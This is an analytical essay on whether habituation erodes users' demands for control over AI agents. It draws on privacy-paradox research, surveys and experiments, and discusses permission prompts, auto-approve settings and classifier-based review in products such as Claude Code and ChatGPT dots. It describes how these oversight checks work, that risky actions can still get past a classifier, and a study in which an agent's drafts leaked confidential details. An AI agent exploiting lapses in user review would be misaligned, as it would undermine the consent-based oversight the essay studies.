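# Habituation and the erosion of user demands for control over AI systems

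## What it means for users to demand control, and how that demand can erode

A user's demand for control over AI is the wish to decide whether to use an AI system, what the system may do and when it must ask first. People can hold that wish without acting on it. Many say in surveys and interviews that AI worries them or that they want more say over it, which researchers call stated concern. Yet the use of AI keeps growing, and people who let AI systems act on their behalf let more of those actions through without reading them. This matters because much of the protection in these products is consent-based oversight, in which the user's informed agreement is the check on what the system does. If users agree without looking, their consent no longer serves as a check, even though the approval step remains.

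Habituation is one possible explanation for why users' demands for control weaken. In psychology, habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus that has no consequence. For example, people who move next to a railway line soon stop noticing the trains, though they are neither tired of listening nor convinced that the trains are quiet. Whether something similar happens to users of AI is disputed, and there are several competing explanations.

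### Agents, permission prompts and auto-approve

Most of the dispute concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as running commands, sending email or buying things, as well as answering questions. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Can Humans Oversee Agents to Prevent Privacy Leakage?*, describe them as systems that make decisions and use tools without the user's continuous intervention.

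OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an everyday example of how its personal agent, Dots, works. A user bought a television a few weeks ago. The dot notices that the same set now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. The dot asks for approval through a permission prompt, where the agent stops before a single action and waits for a yes. If the user tells the dot to stop asking after the fifth such refund, they have switched to auto-approve, a setting that lets an agent act without asking about each action. The refunds still arrive, but the user loses the chance to notice beforehand that the dot is about to claim for the wrong television or send the shop a bank statement as proof of purchase.

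Real products offer many settings between asking every time and never asking. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, by default asks before every file it writes and every command it runs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, this means a developer cannot start a large task and walk away, so some developers turn off all the checks with an option that has "dangerously" in its name. Auto mode is a middle option in which a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and risky, reviews each action before it runs. It allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and the user sees a prompt only if the agent repeatedly tries actions that the classifier blocks. Anthropic warns that some risky actions may still get through. A developer who uses auto mode delegates both the work and the judgement about when a human needs to look at it.

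Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) describes a similar range of settings for dots, based on OpenAI's help pages. "Always ask" makes the dot check with the user before it opens each new website; OpenAI advises against the alternative, "Always allow". The user approves a sign-in with a saved password once, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires. The user has to take over for the most sensitive steps, such as changing a password or transferring money. Users can also write their own rules, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check that runs before a dot acts. Shopping is still near the cautious end of the range. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reported in November that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and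 confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects users to hand over more of this process in time.

### Three levels of control

The television example also shows three levels at which people may want control. The first is whether to use AI at all. A person who does not want software reading the household receipts can decline to set up a dot. The second is how much to delegate. The dot might only watch prices, prepare claims for approval, or file them by itself. The third is the rules that society sets for everyone, such as whether a company may sell an agent that spends money without confirmation, and who pays when it spends wrongly. Users cannot change these rules in a settings menu. Even the refund does not depend only on the user and OpenAI, since Steele notes that some retailers and service providers ban AI agents from their platforms.

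A person may want control at one of these levels and not at another. Someone may run an agent unattended every day and still want a strict law on agents, much as a driver who speeds may vote for speed cameras. Someone else may refuse to use AI and want no new law. Heavy use is therefore weak evidence about which rules users would support, and support for regulation does not by itself show whether a person reads the prompts.

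### How far personal agents have spread

Claude Code is for people who write software. In autumn 2026, personal agents gave many more people the same choices.

Meta released its agent Muse on September 8. On October 21 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). A quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200. In the first week, Meta had to get the payment company Stripe to raise credit limits.

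Far more people can set up an agent than regularly use it. A few weeks after the launch, The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported, from Meta's internal data, that just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week and just over 4 million used it in some way. Those counts predate the 10 million announcement, so dividing them by 10 million would be misleading. But Zuckerberg's own figure of a quarter works out to around 2.5 million daily users, which is a lot for a six-week-old product but far fewer than 10 million. He was also talking to investors, who had every reason to want a large number.

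OpenAI announced Dots on September 29, according to its *Introducing dots*, and at first sold them to individuals only with its $100-a-month plan. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on December 2 the company opened them to $20-a-month subscribers and extended them to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. What a dot can reach depends on the accounts its user connects, so a subscription alone is little evidence of how much power a user has handed over.

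Companies already draw conclusions from such behaviour. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, reports that Zuckerberg took Muse users connecting their email and calendars as a sign that they trusted its security. Perhaps they do, but they may also have connected their email because the assistant is much less useful without it, or because they accepted a suggestion on the set-up screen.

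### Three meanings of erosion

The erosion of user control may mean that users want less control than before. This can be reasonable. If an agent has filed forty correct refund claims, its owner has good reason to check the forty-first less closely. This justified reduction in checking after proven reliability is called earned trust. Users may also want less control for worse reasons, such as having forgotten what could go wrong.

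Erosion may also mean that users want as much control as ever but have stopped exercising it. They would object to what a prompt says if they read it, but they don't read it. People call careless approval after many prompts "approval fatigue", whatever its cause.

In other cases the user has not changed, but a default has taken the decision away. A dot that stays signed in to a shop after one approval does not ask again the next day. The same thing happens on a larger scale in workplaces. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, dots were available from November 18, 2026 in eligible business, education and healthcare workspaces unless an administrator opted out. Employees still create their own dots, but if no administrator looked at the setting, nobody at the organisation decided to allow them.

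Users may want less control, stop exercising control they still want, or exercise less because a default changed, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. If a company's users once read half of their permission prompts and now read a tenth, the drop is equally consistent with users who have rightly come to trust the agent and users who care as much as ever but have stopped looking. If the company also removed the prompts that people read most carefully, the figure may have fallen without any user behaving differently. To show that people want less control, a researcher has to ask them more than once and find that their answers change. To show that they have stopped exercising control they still want, a researcher needs data on both their answers and their behaviour, preferably from the same people. To measure the effect of a default, a researcher should compare users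 who received the new setting with similar users who did not. A survey in which concern about AI holds steady for five years does not show that users are still checking what it does.

### The privacy paradox

Privacy researchers noticed a gap between what people say and what they do long before there were AI agents. For *Studying the Internet Experience*, a Hewlett-Packard study, Brown (2001) interviewed about a dozen internet shoppers in England. People who complained about threats to their privacy still used supermarket loyalty cards, which give a shop a record of what they buy. Brown called this "something of a 'privacy paradox'", but made the observation in passing. The study was exploratory, and its interviews were meant to suggest product ideas rather than test a hypothesis. Hewlett-Packard staff had recruited the participants from among their friends, colleagues and relatives.

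The name became widely known through Susan Barnes, who used it in a different sense in 2006. Her paradox, as *Youth Don't Care?* summarises it, was that adults worry about invasions of privacy while teenagers freely give away personal information. There is no contradiction in this, because the adults and the teenagers are different people. Barnes also explained the teenagers' behaviour by saying that they often did not realise how public the internet was. Even the contrast between the generations is doubtful. *young people are the most likely to take action* (2014) reports that younger people were more likely than older ones to have taken steps to protect their information on social networks, even after allowing for education and other characteristics. Later writers widened the term to cover what Brown had noticed, the reported mismatch between people's stated concern for privacy and their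 own readiness to give data away. The term is still used in that sense, and many experiments have tested whether the mismatch exists.

The privacy paradox is the usual model for AI, partly because the two puzzles are similar and partly because an agent needs personal data to do its work. Zhang and colleagues apply it directly to AI agents, distinguishing revealed preferences, which an observer infers from a person's choices, from informed preferences, which the person would have if fully informed and rational. Each of their 300 participants wrote a message, such as a reply to an email, and then compared it with an agent's version that contained details unsuitable for the recipient. Nearly half (48%) preferred the agent's version or thought both equally good. The researchers then pointed out the sensitive details and asked how harmful it would be to share them. By the participants' own ratings,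 the rate of harmful disclosure was 15.7% in the messages they wrote themselves. It rose to 38.4% when the researchers counted those who preferred the agent's version, and to 55.0% when they added those who thought both equally good.

Most participants gave no sign of having noticed the leaks. Only 9.7% fell into the group that the researchers labelled "Privacy Paradox", people who put into their own drafts the details that they later rated as harmful. Approving a text without registering its contents was much more common than knowing the risk and going ahead anyway. The experiment dates from 2024 and the agent's leaks were built into it, so it does not measure how often current agents leak. Each person also did the task only once, so the experiment cannot show a demand for control eroding over time.

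Privacy is a poor model for delegation in one respect. A shopper who has told a website their date of birth cannot make its owner forget it, but a user who delegates to an agent grants it continuing power that they can watch and withdraw. Xcelcor explains that a dot's owner can open a list of what it is doing and has done, sign it out of a website, pause it or delete it. A quick yes to an agent may therefore be weaker evidence of what a person values than a quick yes to a data request, since the person may be counting on stepping in later. But unlike a single disclosure, an agent that works for months needs repeated checking, so the user has many more chances to stop paying attention. The two cases also overlap because agents collect data as they work. Turning off ChatGPT's memory stops it from sharing memories with the dot, but does not delete what the dot already has.

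### Five views of the gap

The literature on privacy and AI contains five views of why people's behaviour differs from their stated concern. Several could be true at once, whether for different people or for the same person on different days.

- The revealed preference view holds that choices are the best guide to what people want, so users who give control away do not value it as much as they tell interviewers.
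- Critics of the paradox reply that the gap is overstated, and that people who worry more do behave more cautiously once researchers measure both things properly.
- On the habituation view, users go on caring, but a prompt that has appeared many times without consequence no longer gets their attention.
- Bounded rationality means that people decide with limited attention, information and computing power and are open to predictable biases, so that they may want control and still make choices that give it away.
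- Resignation is the condition of people who want control, no longer expect to get it, and so do not try.

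## The view that behaviour shows what people really want

People who tell a pollster that they want more control over AI give up nothing by saying so. They can also ask for privacy, low prices and an assistant that never interrupts, because they don't have to trade one for another. They may also pick the answer that sounds responsible. Their actual choices involve trade-offs, since connecting their email to an agent gets them its help but exposes them to risk, while refusing means going without the help. Defenders of the revealed preference view therefore think that users who switch off permission prompts most likely do so because they prefer to work without them.

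The legal scholar Richard Posner and the economists George Stigler and Jack Hirshleifer applied this kind of reasoning to personal information around 1980. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) quotes Stigler's claim that "in voluntary transactions there is no reason to interfere to protect one party". In his view, the tastes of the two sides determine how much information changes hands. He limited his argument against interference to voluntary transactions in which the usual competition prevails.

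Much policy depends on whether this view is right. Kokolakis (2015) observes in *Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour* that governments justify privacy rules by pointing to public concern. If people's behaviour shows that they care little about privacy despite what they say, that justification weakens, and companies have a reason to collect more data.

### Experiments on what people give away

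*E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce* (Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt, 2001) compared what people said about privacy with what they disclosed in an online shop, which the researchers opened at Humboldt University in Berlin in December 2000. The 206 volunteers, nearly all students, shopped for a compact camera or a winter jacket. They spent their own money, and a lottery gave one in ten the right to buy at 60% off. Before shopping, they filled in a questionnaire about privacy and signed one of two privacy statements. The milder one listed their rights under EU law. The harsher one warned that their data would go to an anonymous entity and that the researchers did not know how it would use the data.

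An animated sales assistant called Luci then invited each shopper to leave a home address, without giving a reason, and offered to ask up to 56 multiple-choice questions. Some were about the product, such as how strong a zoom the shopper wanted, but others had little to do with it, such as how photogenic or conceited the shopper was. Every question had a "no answer" button.

The researchers analysed 171 of the shoppers and sorted them by their questionnaire answers. The most worried group, whom they called privacy fundamentalists, still answered 86% of Luci's questions, only about ten percentage points less than the least worried group. In an earlier test, other volunteers had rated about a third of the questions as rather illegitimate, so the fundamentalists must have answered more than half of those on average. The choice of privacy statement made no significant difference.

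This is good evidence that worry about privacy does not stop people from answering questions in a shop, but weaker evidence that the worry is empty. Cofone cites the experiment as showing that people with high and low concern disclosed the same amount, but this was not true of home addresses, which 13 of the 50 fundamentalists (26%) left, compared with 27 of the 42 least worried shoppers (64%). The researchers also encouraged answers by telling everyone that the search engine would not work properly without truthful replies, and they could not tell from their logs whether the replies were true.

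A general worry about privacy is also vague, which makes it hard to compare with an answer about cameras. Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne made a closer comparison in 2007, in two studies that Kokolakis describes. They asked students whether they would be willing to disclose particular pieces of information. Several weeks later, a market researcher asked the same students for the same kind of information, and they disclosed significantly more than they had said they would. In the second study, students who perceived more risk intended to disclose less, but the researchers found no support for their hypothesis that trust would explain what students actually disclosed.

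The questions matched, so vague wording cannot explain this gap. A defender of revealed preference would say that the second answer counts, since the students gave it when they actually had to hand something over. But a person who discloses more than they planned has mispredicted their own behaviour, which does not settle whether the plan or the behaviour better reflects what they want. Someone who plans to leave a party at eleven and stays until two may have discovered that they like parties, or may later regret staying.

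Prices allow a more exact test. Kokolakis describes an experiment by Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch in which people bought a DVD from one of two nearly identical online shops. The first asked for the buyer's income and full date of birth, the second for a favourite colour and year of birth. When the first shop was one euro cheaper, almost everyone bought there. Afterwards, 95% said they were interested in protecting their personal information.

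A buyer who chose the cheaper shop revealed only that keeping those details private was worth less than one euro to them on that occasion, and it may still have been worth something. When the prices were equal, buyers split evenly between the shops, which is more awkward for privacy advocates. These buyers may not have cared, or they may not have compared the forms, in which case their choices don't show which shop's terms they preferred, because they didn't know how the terms differed. In experiments by Egelman and colleagues, which Kokolakis also reviews, privacy-conscious smartphone users would pay $1.50 on top of a $0.49 price for an app that requested fewer permissions, but only when they saw the apps' permission requests side by side.

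The best-known experiment, reported in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026; first version 2017), was part of the launch of a digital wallet for thousands of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered some students pizza in return. This small incentive sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy.

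Here the students were making real decisions about real people, so the result is hard to dismiss as an effect of the laboratory. It fits the revealed preference view well, but the way the same students chose their wallets counts against that view. The researchers listed the wallets in random order, and the order affected which wallet students ended up with, often contrary to their stated privacy preferences. A student who takes a wallet because it is listed first reveals very little about privacy. Students also gave up data more readily after reading reassuring but irrelevant information, while more information about the actual trade-offs did not bring their choices closer to their stated preferences. Choices influenced in this way are a poor measure of a settled taste. The legal scholar Daniel Solove makes the broader reply that such decisions about particular situations are different from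 general attitudes.

### The privacy calculus

People can care about privacy and still give data away without contradicting themselves, provided they get enough in return. Researchers call this weighing of benefit against risk the privacy calculus. *Rethinking the Trade-Off* (Peng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Laufer and Wolfe's 1977 work on offline disclosure. The benefits may be money, convenience, entertainment or closer friendships. The risks include identity theft, misuse of the data and other people's disapproval. A person discloses when the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. A shopper can truthfully tell a pollster that fraud worries them and still share their data for a $1 discount. If they see a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $500 fraud, they expect to lose only 50 cents.

 

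The privacy calculus model has a mixed record. According to *Digital natives aren't concerned much about privacy, or are they?*, a review by Gerber, Gerber and Volkamer found strong evidence that the model is among the best predictors of what people disclose. But Peng and colleagues reviewed 119 studies of the model and report that measures of the downsides often fail to predict disclosure. If people weighed the downsides, those who saw more risk should have disclosed less.

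Mismatched measurements may partly explain why cost sometimes fails to predict disclosure. A researcher might ask people about data collection by companies, then count how many intimate feelings they post. Peng and colleagues found such mismatches in 66% of the studies where cost did not predict disclosure, compared with 32% of those where it did.

People may also be unable to weigh the risk of disclosing personal information against the benefit because they do not know the risk. Cofone tested this in an online field experiment that put a price on two things, a commitment that binds a person's later choices and the flexibility to revise them. People who disclose because they give in to temptation should value the commitment, while people who are unsure of the risk should value the flexibility. Participants favoured flexibility, and Cofone concludes that they are uncertain of the risk when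 they disclose but still value privacy. The result is better evidence that they are uncertain than that they value privacy, since a person can be unsure about a risk and also not mind it much.

### What it is worth to read an agent's prompts

The same arithmetic applies to delegation, where keeping control takes the user's time. If a developer's agent shows 200 permission prompts a day and each takes 15 seconds to read, reading them all takes 50 minutes, worth $50 at $60 an hour. If one prompt in 10,000 would cause $5,000 of harm if approved, the expected harm is 50 cents a prompt, or $100 a day.

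| How the developer reviews | Daily cost of time | Expected harm avoided per day | Net gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Reads everything, catches 14% of harmful prompts | $50 | $14 | −$36 |
| Reads everything, catches all harmful prompts | $50 | $100 | $50 |

The 14% is close to 13.6%, a catch rate that researchers have measured among users of AI agents. At that rate, the developer is better off not reading the prompts. Reading is worthwhile when the catch rate, multiplied by the probability and size of the harm, exceeds the cost of reading. Here a prompt costs 25 cents to read and carries 50 cents of expected harm, so the developer has to catch half of the harmful prompts to break even. A glance that still caught 14% would be worthwhile only if it took about four seconds or less.

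Stopping checks can therefore be rational, but it doesn't show that the developer places little value on control. They would gain from a perfect check at any price up to $100 a day, but the check they rejected costs $50 and saves $14. Their decision doesn't reflect earned trust either, since the agent is as risky as it was on the first day. Without checks, they accept the full $100 of expected harm, so running the agent this way makes sense only if its work is worth more than that. Otherwise, it is rational to delegate less.

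The developer may also be able to read only the risky prompts. If, say, all the risk lay in the ten of the 200 prompts that involved payments, reading those ten would cost $2.50 a day and save $14, even at a 14% catch rate. Ceasing to read any prompts is rational only when the developer cannot tell in advance which ones matter.

All of this assumes that the developer knows the odds, which real users rarely do. If one prompt in 10,000 were harmful, about two-thirds of developers who approved everything would get through their first 20 working days without any harm. Those developers would have the same experience if the risk were one in a million. A developer who stops reading prompts after a month without harm may be right, but the decision reflects a guess about the risk as much as a preference about control.

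Users can also misjudge an agent's output. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, one man preferred the agent's draft to his own because it was well structured and gave specific details about his work. Some of those details were confidential, and he later rated their disclosure as very harmful. Anyone who inferred his wishes from his choice would have concluded that he wanted to send the confidential details.

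Refusal also has to be feasible. A developer who can choose only between 200 prompts a day and none shows which of the two they prefer, but not whether they would prefer an option the product does not offer. Even small obstacles can change what people choose. In *Designing Consent*, a field experiment that randomised the design of websites' cookie consent banners, users accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the design did not steer them, which supports the view that many people do not mind being tracked. But when some options took extra clicks, users shifted strongly towards whatever was easier to reach. An employee whose deadlines assume that an agent runs unattended faces a much larger obstacle to supervising it than an extra click.

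Even a free and well-informed choice shows only what the person making it prefers. The students who traded their friends' email addresses for pizza gave away their friends' privacy, and an agent with access to someone's inbox can disclose what other people have written there. Suppose the $5,000 harm in the example falls on the developer's clients. Perfect review would still prevent $100 of expected harm a day, but it would cost the developer $50 and save them nothing. A developer who cared only about their own costs would stop reviewing, and the clients would bear the losses from a choice they didn't make.

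## The view that concern does shape behaviour and the paradox is overstated

Many researchers think the privacy paradox is largely a product of how studies have tested for it. Some blame measurement, because many studies asked people about privacy in general and then observed one specific behaviour. Solove (2021), in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, blames faulty logic, because a person's choice about risk in one situation does not show how much they value privacy. If measurement is the problem, better questions should reveal a closer match between concern and behaviour, but Solove doubts the two can match because he thinks they are about different things.

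### Matching the question to the act

How worried people say they are about AI would be a poor predictor of whether they read the prompt before letting an agent reorder printer ink, even if everyone acted consistently with their concerns. Someone who tells a pollster they worry about AI may be thinking of job losses or faked videos and have no objection to an agent ordering ink.

The psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen turned this point into a rule, the compatibility principle. *Disentangling the Paradox of the Privacy Paradox on Social Media* (Wang, Dienlin and Metzger, 2026) explains that measures of attitude and behaviour should match in action, target, context and time. For the printer ink, a matching question would be how worried the person is about this agent buying household supplies this month, from a shop they already use, without showing them the order. Early privacy researchers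 often broke the rule by asking "How concerned are you about your online privacy?" and using the answer to predict whether someone gave their real name on a website.

In a 2023 specification curve analysis, Philipp Masur ran the same data through many defensible combinations of measures and methods to measure how much the choice of question affected the results. According to Peng and colleagues, the way he measured concern accounted for about 55% of the variation in results between those combinations. Questions that closely matched the behaviour gave larger and more consistent effects. Two teams with the same respondents could therefore disagree about whether there was a paradox because they asked different questions.

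However, the more closely a question about concern matches the behaviour, the less surprising it is that concern and behaviour agree. For example, if someone says that posting holiday photos worries them and a minute later says that they rarely post any, the two answers are nearly the same.

The gap between concern and behaviour sometimes remains even when studies match specific concerns to specific behaviours. Solove describes a 2005 study by Acquisti and Grossklags in which 87.5% of people who were highly concerned about the collection of details such as their name and address had signed up for a loyalty card with their real details. In *Is There a Reverse Privacy Paradox?*, Colnago, Cranor and Acquisti (2023) cite other cases, including one in which attitudes specifically to app privacy did not predict which apps people downloaded. Poor measurement probably explains part of the gap, but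 not all of it.

### A choice about risk is not a statement of value

Solove gives the example of a woman who tells an online bookshop the name of her favourite book in return for $1 off. He argues that her choice shows only that, on this occasion, she thought the risk of telling this shop was low enough to accept for a dollar. It does not show that $1 is the value she places on privacy in general, her own privacy, her personal data or even the data about this book. If the book were highly critical of her employer and the information were going to her boss, she would probably want far more.

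On this view, people who disclose information are judging a risk that depends on who receives it and what they may do with it. Solove points out that the shops in the German DVD experiment had to follow EU privacy law. Buyers who disclosed their income to save a euro kept their legal rights over the data and could reasonably expect no harm from a shop. He suggests that privacy law lowers the price people accept for their data because it makes disclosure safer. If so, a low price is a bad argument for weakening the law.

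Solove finds support in Zeynep Tufekci's study of social network users. Many of them shared their religion, political views and sexual orientation. But men's odds of sharing their phone number were three times women's, even after Tufekci controlled for differences in privacy concerns. Solove attributes this gap to women avoiding a specific risk, unwanted contact. A general taste for secrecy would not explain why people guarded a phone number more closely than their religion.

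In Cofone's experiment, which bears on the same claim, 357 participants in the United States chose between two Starbucks gift cards. One was worth $7, but its holder's name and favourite drink would appear on a promotional website. The other was worth $5 and involved no publicity. Participants could also wait a week, learn more about the website and then choose. In the control group, 53% took the $7 card at once, 25% took the private card and 22% waited. Those who took the private card gave up $2 to keep a harmless fact off a website, which is hard to explain if people place no value on privacy.

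The evidence that uncertainty about risk drives such choices is weaker. When choosing at once cost a dollar, the share who waited rose to 61%. When waiting cost a dollar, the share fell only to 14%, a change that was not statistically significant. Cofone interprets this as a preference for keeping options open, but people who cared only about the extra dollar would also have waited in the first case. A cleaner test compares the 17 of 118 people who paid a dollar to keep their options open with the 12 of 120 who paid a dollar to lock in the private card early. Those numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion, as Cofone partly concedes.

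Solove's argument also makes stated concern almost too hard to challenge. If no choice ever counts as evidence of how much people value privacy, it is unclear what a person who did not value it would do differently. One sale of a book title is very weak evidence, but if someone accepted every risk, from every company, for years and at any price, that would surely be some evidence of how little they valued privacy. Similarly, when a user approves one refund claim by an AI agent, it shows only that they thought that claim was safe enough. Approving everything for a year is better evidence of indifference, though not proof.

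His point about policy does not depend on any of this. He writes that if the average person would agree to stop criticising the government for $10, nobody would conclude that free speech is worth $10. A society may have reasons to protect privacy that are not reflected in the price individuals accept for their own data.

### What the pooled studies found

Most of the statistical evidence comes from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. *Online privacy concerns and privacy management* (Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcilar, 2017) combined 166 studies from 34 countries, with 75,269 participants. People who worried more about privacy were less likely to use online services and to share information, and more likely to take protective measures, but concern did not predict whether people used social networks. The average correlation between concern and sharing was −0.13 (95% confidence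 interval −0.18 to −0.07), on a scale from −1 to 1 where zero means no linear relationship. Wang and colleagues report that a later meta-analysis, *Privacy concern and its consequences* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023), linked concern to both the intention to protect oneself and actual protective behaviour. They describe the effects in this literature as small.

A 2020 meta-analysis by Yu and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.063 between concern and disclosure and concluded that the paradox does exist. Dienlin and Sun (2021), in *Does the privacy paradox exist?*, reanalysed the figures and found several faults. Yu and colleagues had tested only for a direct effect of concern on disclosure, leaving out any effect through people's intentions. One would expect concern to work through intentions, since a worried person decides to disclose less and then does so. Yu and colleagues had also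 treated the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect, and two of the statistics behind their conclusion were wrong.

Dienlin and Sun calculated that the data were about four times as likely if there was a small negative correlation (around −0.10) as if there was none, which is moderate evidence against the paradox. Another of their tests, which treated any correlation between −0.05 and 0.05 as too small to matter, gave a less clear result. Baruh and colleagues' interval lies entirely outside that range, but Yu and colleagues' overlaps it, so Dienlin and Sun suspended judgement on Yu and colleagues' result.

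Newer work has continued to find a link between concern and behaviour. Wang and colleagues surveyed 1,398 American adults who used social media in early 2023. They asked separately about threats from other users, such as a boss or a former partner, and threats from institutions, such as advertisers and government agencies. Worry about other users correlated at 0.21 with protective steps against them, such as limiting who sees a post. The correlation for institutions was 0.25.

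Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to matching their questions by audience, but their figures give that explanation little support. Worry about institutions correlated at 0.21 with protection against other users, and worry about other users correlated at 0.22 with protection against institutions. These mismatched pairs correlated about as strongly as the matched ones. Perhaps matching the context was enough, since all the questions were about social media, or perhaps some people are careful in general.

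The evidence for this view depends heavily on one circle of researchers. Tobias Dienlin is an author of the reanalysis, the American survey and the German panel study described below, and he has declared that most of his studies went against the paradox. This is a reason for caution, though it does not make the studies wrong. The wider field is also unsettled. Luu and Harrison (2026), in *Understanding Information Privacy Concerns*, reviewed 305 papers because conflicting results still obscured the causes and consequences of privacy concern.

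### What a correlation of 0.13 means

Baruh and colleagues found a correlation of −0.13 between privacy concern and how much people share. Squaring that figure gives the proportion of variation in sharing that is associated with concern, which is 1.7%. More than 98% is associated with other things, such as what people get in return, what their friends do, the default settings, and errors in the survey.

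Another way to picture the figure is to take 100 people who worry more than the median person. About 50 of them would share less than the median person if worry and sharing were unrelated, and about 54 would if the correlation were −0.13. The table gives both figures for the correlations above. The last column assumes that worry and behaviour both follow a bell curve.

| What the researchers compared | Correlation | Variation shared | More cautious than the median, per 100 worried people |
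|---|---|---|---|
| Concern and disclosure, Yu and colleagues | −0.06 | 0.4% | 52 |
| Concern and sharing, Baruh and colleagues | −0.13 | 1.7% | 54 |
| Concern and protection against other users, Wang and colleagues | 0.21 | 4.4% | 57 |
| Concern and protection against institutions, Wang and colleagues | 0.25 | 6.3% | 58 |

These figures count against the claim that worry has no effect on behaviour. But knowing how worried a particular user is would help very little in predicting what that user will do.

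### Differences between people and changes within one person

The studies so far mostly compare worried people with less worried people. Following one person who becomes more or less worried is a different comparison, and it can even give the opposite result. For example, fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but a typist who speeds up will usually make more mistakes than before.

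In *A Longitudinal Analysis of the Privacy Paradox* (2023), Dienlin, Masur and Trepte interviewed 1,403 people, a representative sample of the German population, three times at six-month intervals. Palloks, writing for the University of Vienna, dates the study to between May 2014 and May 2015. The researchers used a statistical model that separates changes from a person's own baseline from differences between people. If Anna's worry is usually 5 out of 7 and rises to 6 in November, they can test whether she shared less that month than she usually does, separately from whether she shares less than her neighbour.

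Dienlin, Masur and Trepte found that people who worried more than others shared slightly less, and that people also shared slightly less at times when they were more worried than usual. The second result is more valuable because stable differences between people cannot easily explain it. Age, education or a cautious temperament could make some people both more worried and more private, but these hardly change in a year. Something that does change could still explain the result. For example, news of a data breach might raise someone's worry and also lead them to close an account they had already stopped using.

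The study also found some gap between attitudes and behaviour. People who worried more had substantially more negative attitudes to sharing information but shared only slightly less of it.

The same distinction applies to the erosion of users' demands for control. A survey finding that worried users read more permission prompts would not show that a user whose worry fades will read fewer. The average can also mislead, because the share of prompts that users read may fall when millions of less worried people start using agents, even if no individual changes.

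### People who say they do not care but protect themselves

Colnago and colleagues looked for the reverse of the privacy paradox, in people who dismiss privacy but protect it. They begin with an anecdote about the US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia. After he gave a 2009 speech that seemed to belittle online privacy concerns, a law professor had his students compile a dossier on Scalia from the internet, including his home address and his wife's personal email address. Scalia called the exercise legal but an example of "abominably poor judgment".

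The researchers first asked 60 people what they did to protect their privacy and listed 77 behaviours, such as shredding documents, using a false name online and lowering one's voice. Another 255 people were each asked about ten of these, chosen at random, and on average had done 7.7 of them at least once. Three days later, 73 of these people rated a series of statements about privacy. Although 23% agreed that "My life is an open book", 99% wanted to keep at least some parts of their lives private, so nearly all of those who called their life an open book must also have wanted some privacy.

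Some mismatch between a dismissive view and a protective act appeared in 71% of participants. That figure is generous, because one dismissive answer and one protective act could be enough. It fell to 27% when the researchers counted only people who agreed that they were perhaps not particularly concerned about privacy, and to 23% when they also excluded behaviours not done mainly for privacy. Even the stricter figures are rough, because the sample was small and came entirely from an American online panel.

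When participants' behaviour did not match their general statements about privacy, the most common explanation, given in 43% of cases, was that the protective behaviour had reduced their concern. One participant did not worry about people seeing their information because of the settings they had in place. Others were concerned only in certain situations; one was happy to use public Wi-Fi, but not for banking.

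If precautions reduce worry, surveys will understate how much worry leads to precautions. Someone who was worried enough to bar an agent from their email and bank account may later truthfully tell a pollster that agents don't worry them. A researcher would record a cautious user with no concern, which would weaken the correlation between concern and caution even though concern led to the restrictions. A fall in stated concern about AI therefore need not mean that people want less control, because some of them may already have the control they wanted.

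### Small effects and strong conveniences

A correlation shows whether worried people behave differently from others, but not how cautiously people behave overall. In the Berlin shopping experiment, the most worried group answered fewer of the sales assistant's questions than the least worried group but still answered most of them, so critics and defenders of the paradox can both cite the experiment. In Wang and colleagues' survey, average worry was above the midpoint of its scale, while average use of protective steps was below the midpoint of its scale. The two scales are not directly comparable, but the respondents do not appear to act on their worries most of the time.

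Convenience and other benefits may outweigh concern. Solove describes a study by Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler of people who used Gmail when Google scanned the content of emails. On average, they rated the scanning 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness. Only about 35% would pay anything for a service without it, and the median amount they would pay was $15 a year. The worry and the choice concerned the same practice in the same product, so a mismatch in the questions cannot easily explain the result. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the benefits people saw in Facebook were a better predictor of what they disclosed than their privacy concerns were.

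People who see benefits in sharing data can still act on their concerns. Wang and colleagues expected the link between worry and protection to be weaker among people who saw more benefit in sharing data with companies and other institutions, but it was slightly stronger. They suggest that these people may know more about how companies use data, though they did not test this.

Self-reporting adds doubt. In Wang and colleagues' survey, the same people described their worries and their precautions in one sitting. Anyone who likes to appear careful could exaggerate both, which would inflate the correlation. Careless answers would push it towards zero, and which error is larger is hard to know. Baruh and colleagues found similar results for intentions and actual behaviour, except for information sharing, the behaviour at the centre of the paradox.

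Concern may also affect how people use a technology more than whether they use it. Wang and colleagues mention one study in which privacy concerns about voice assistants were not significantly related to people's intention to adopt them. In another, smart speaker owners who worried more were more likely to switch the speakers off during private conversations or delete recordings. But Thompson and Mullins (2025), in *The influence of privacy concern on AI adoption*, found a moderate negative correlation of −0.32 between privacy concern and AI adoption.

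Wang and colleagues note that small effects can add up. A user who is slightly more careful with every prompt will avoid more harm over a thousand prompts than over ten, if the extra care lasts. There is little evidence here about whether it does.

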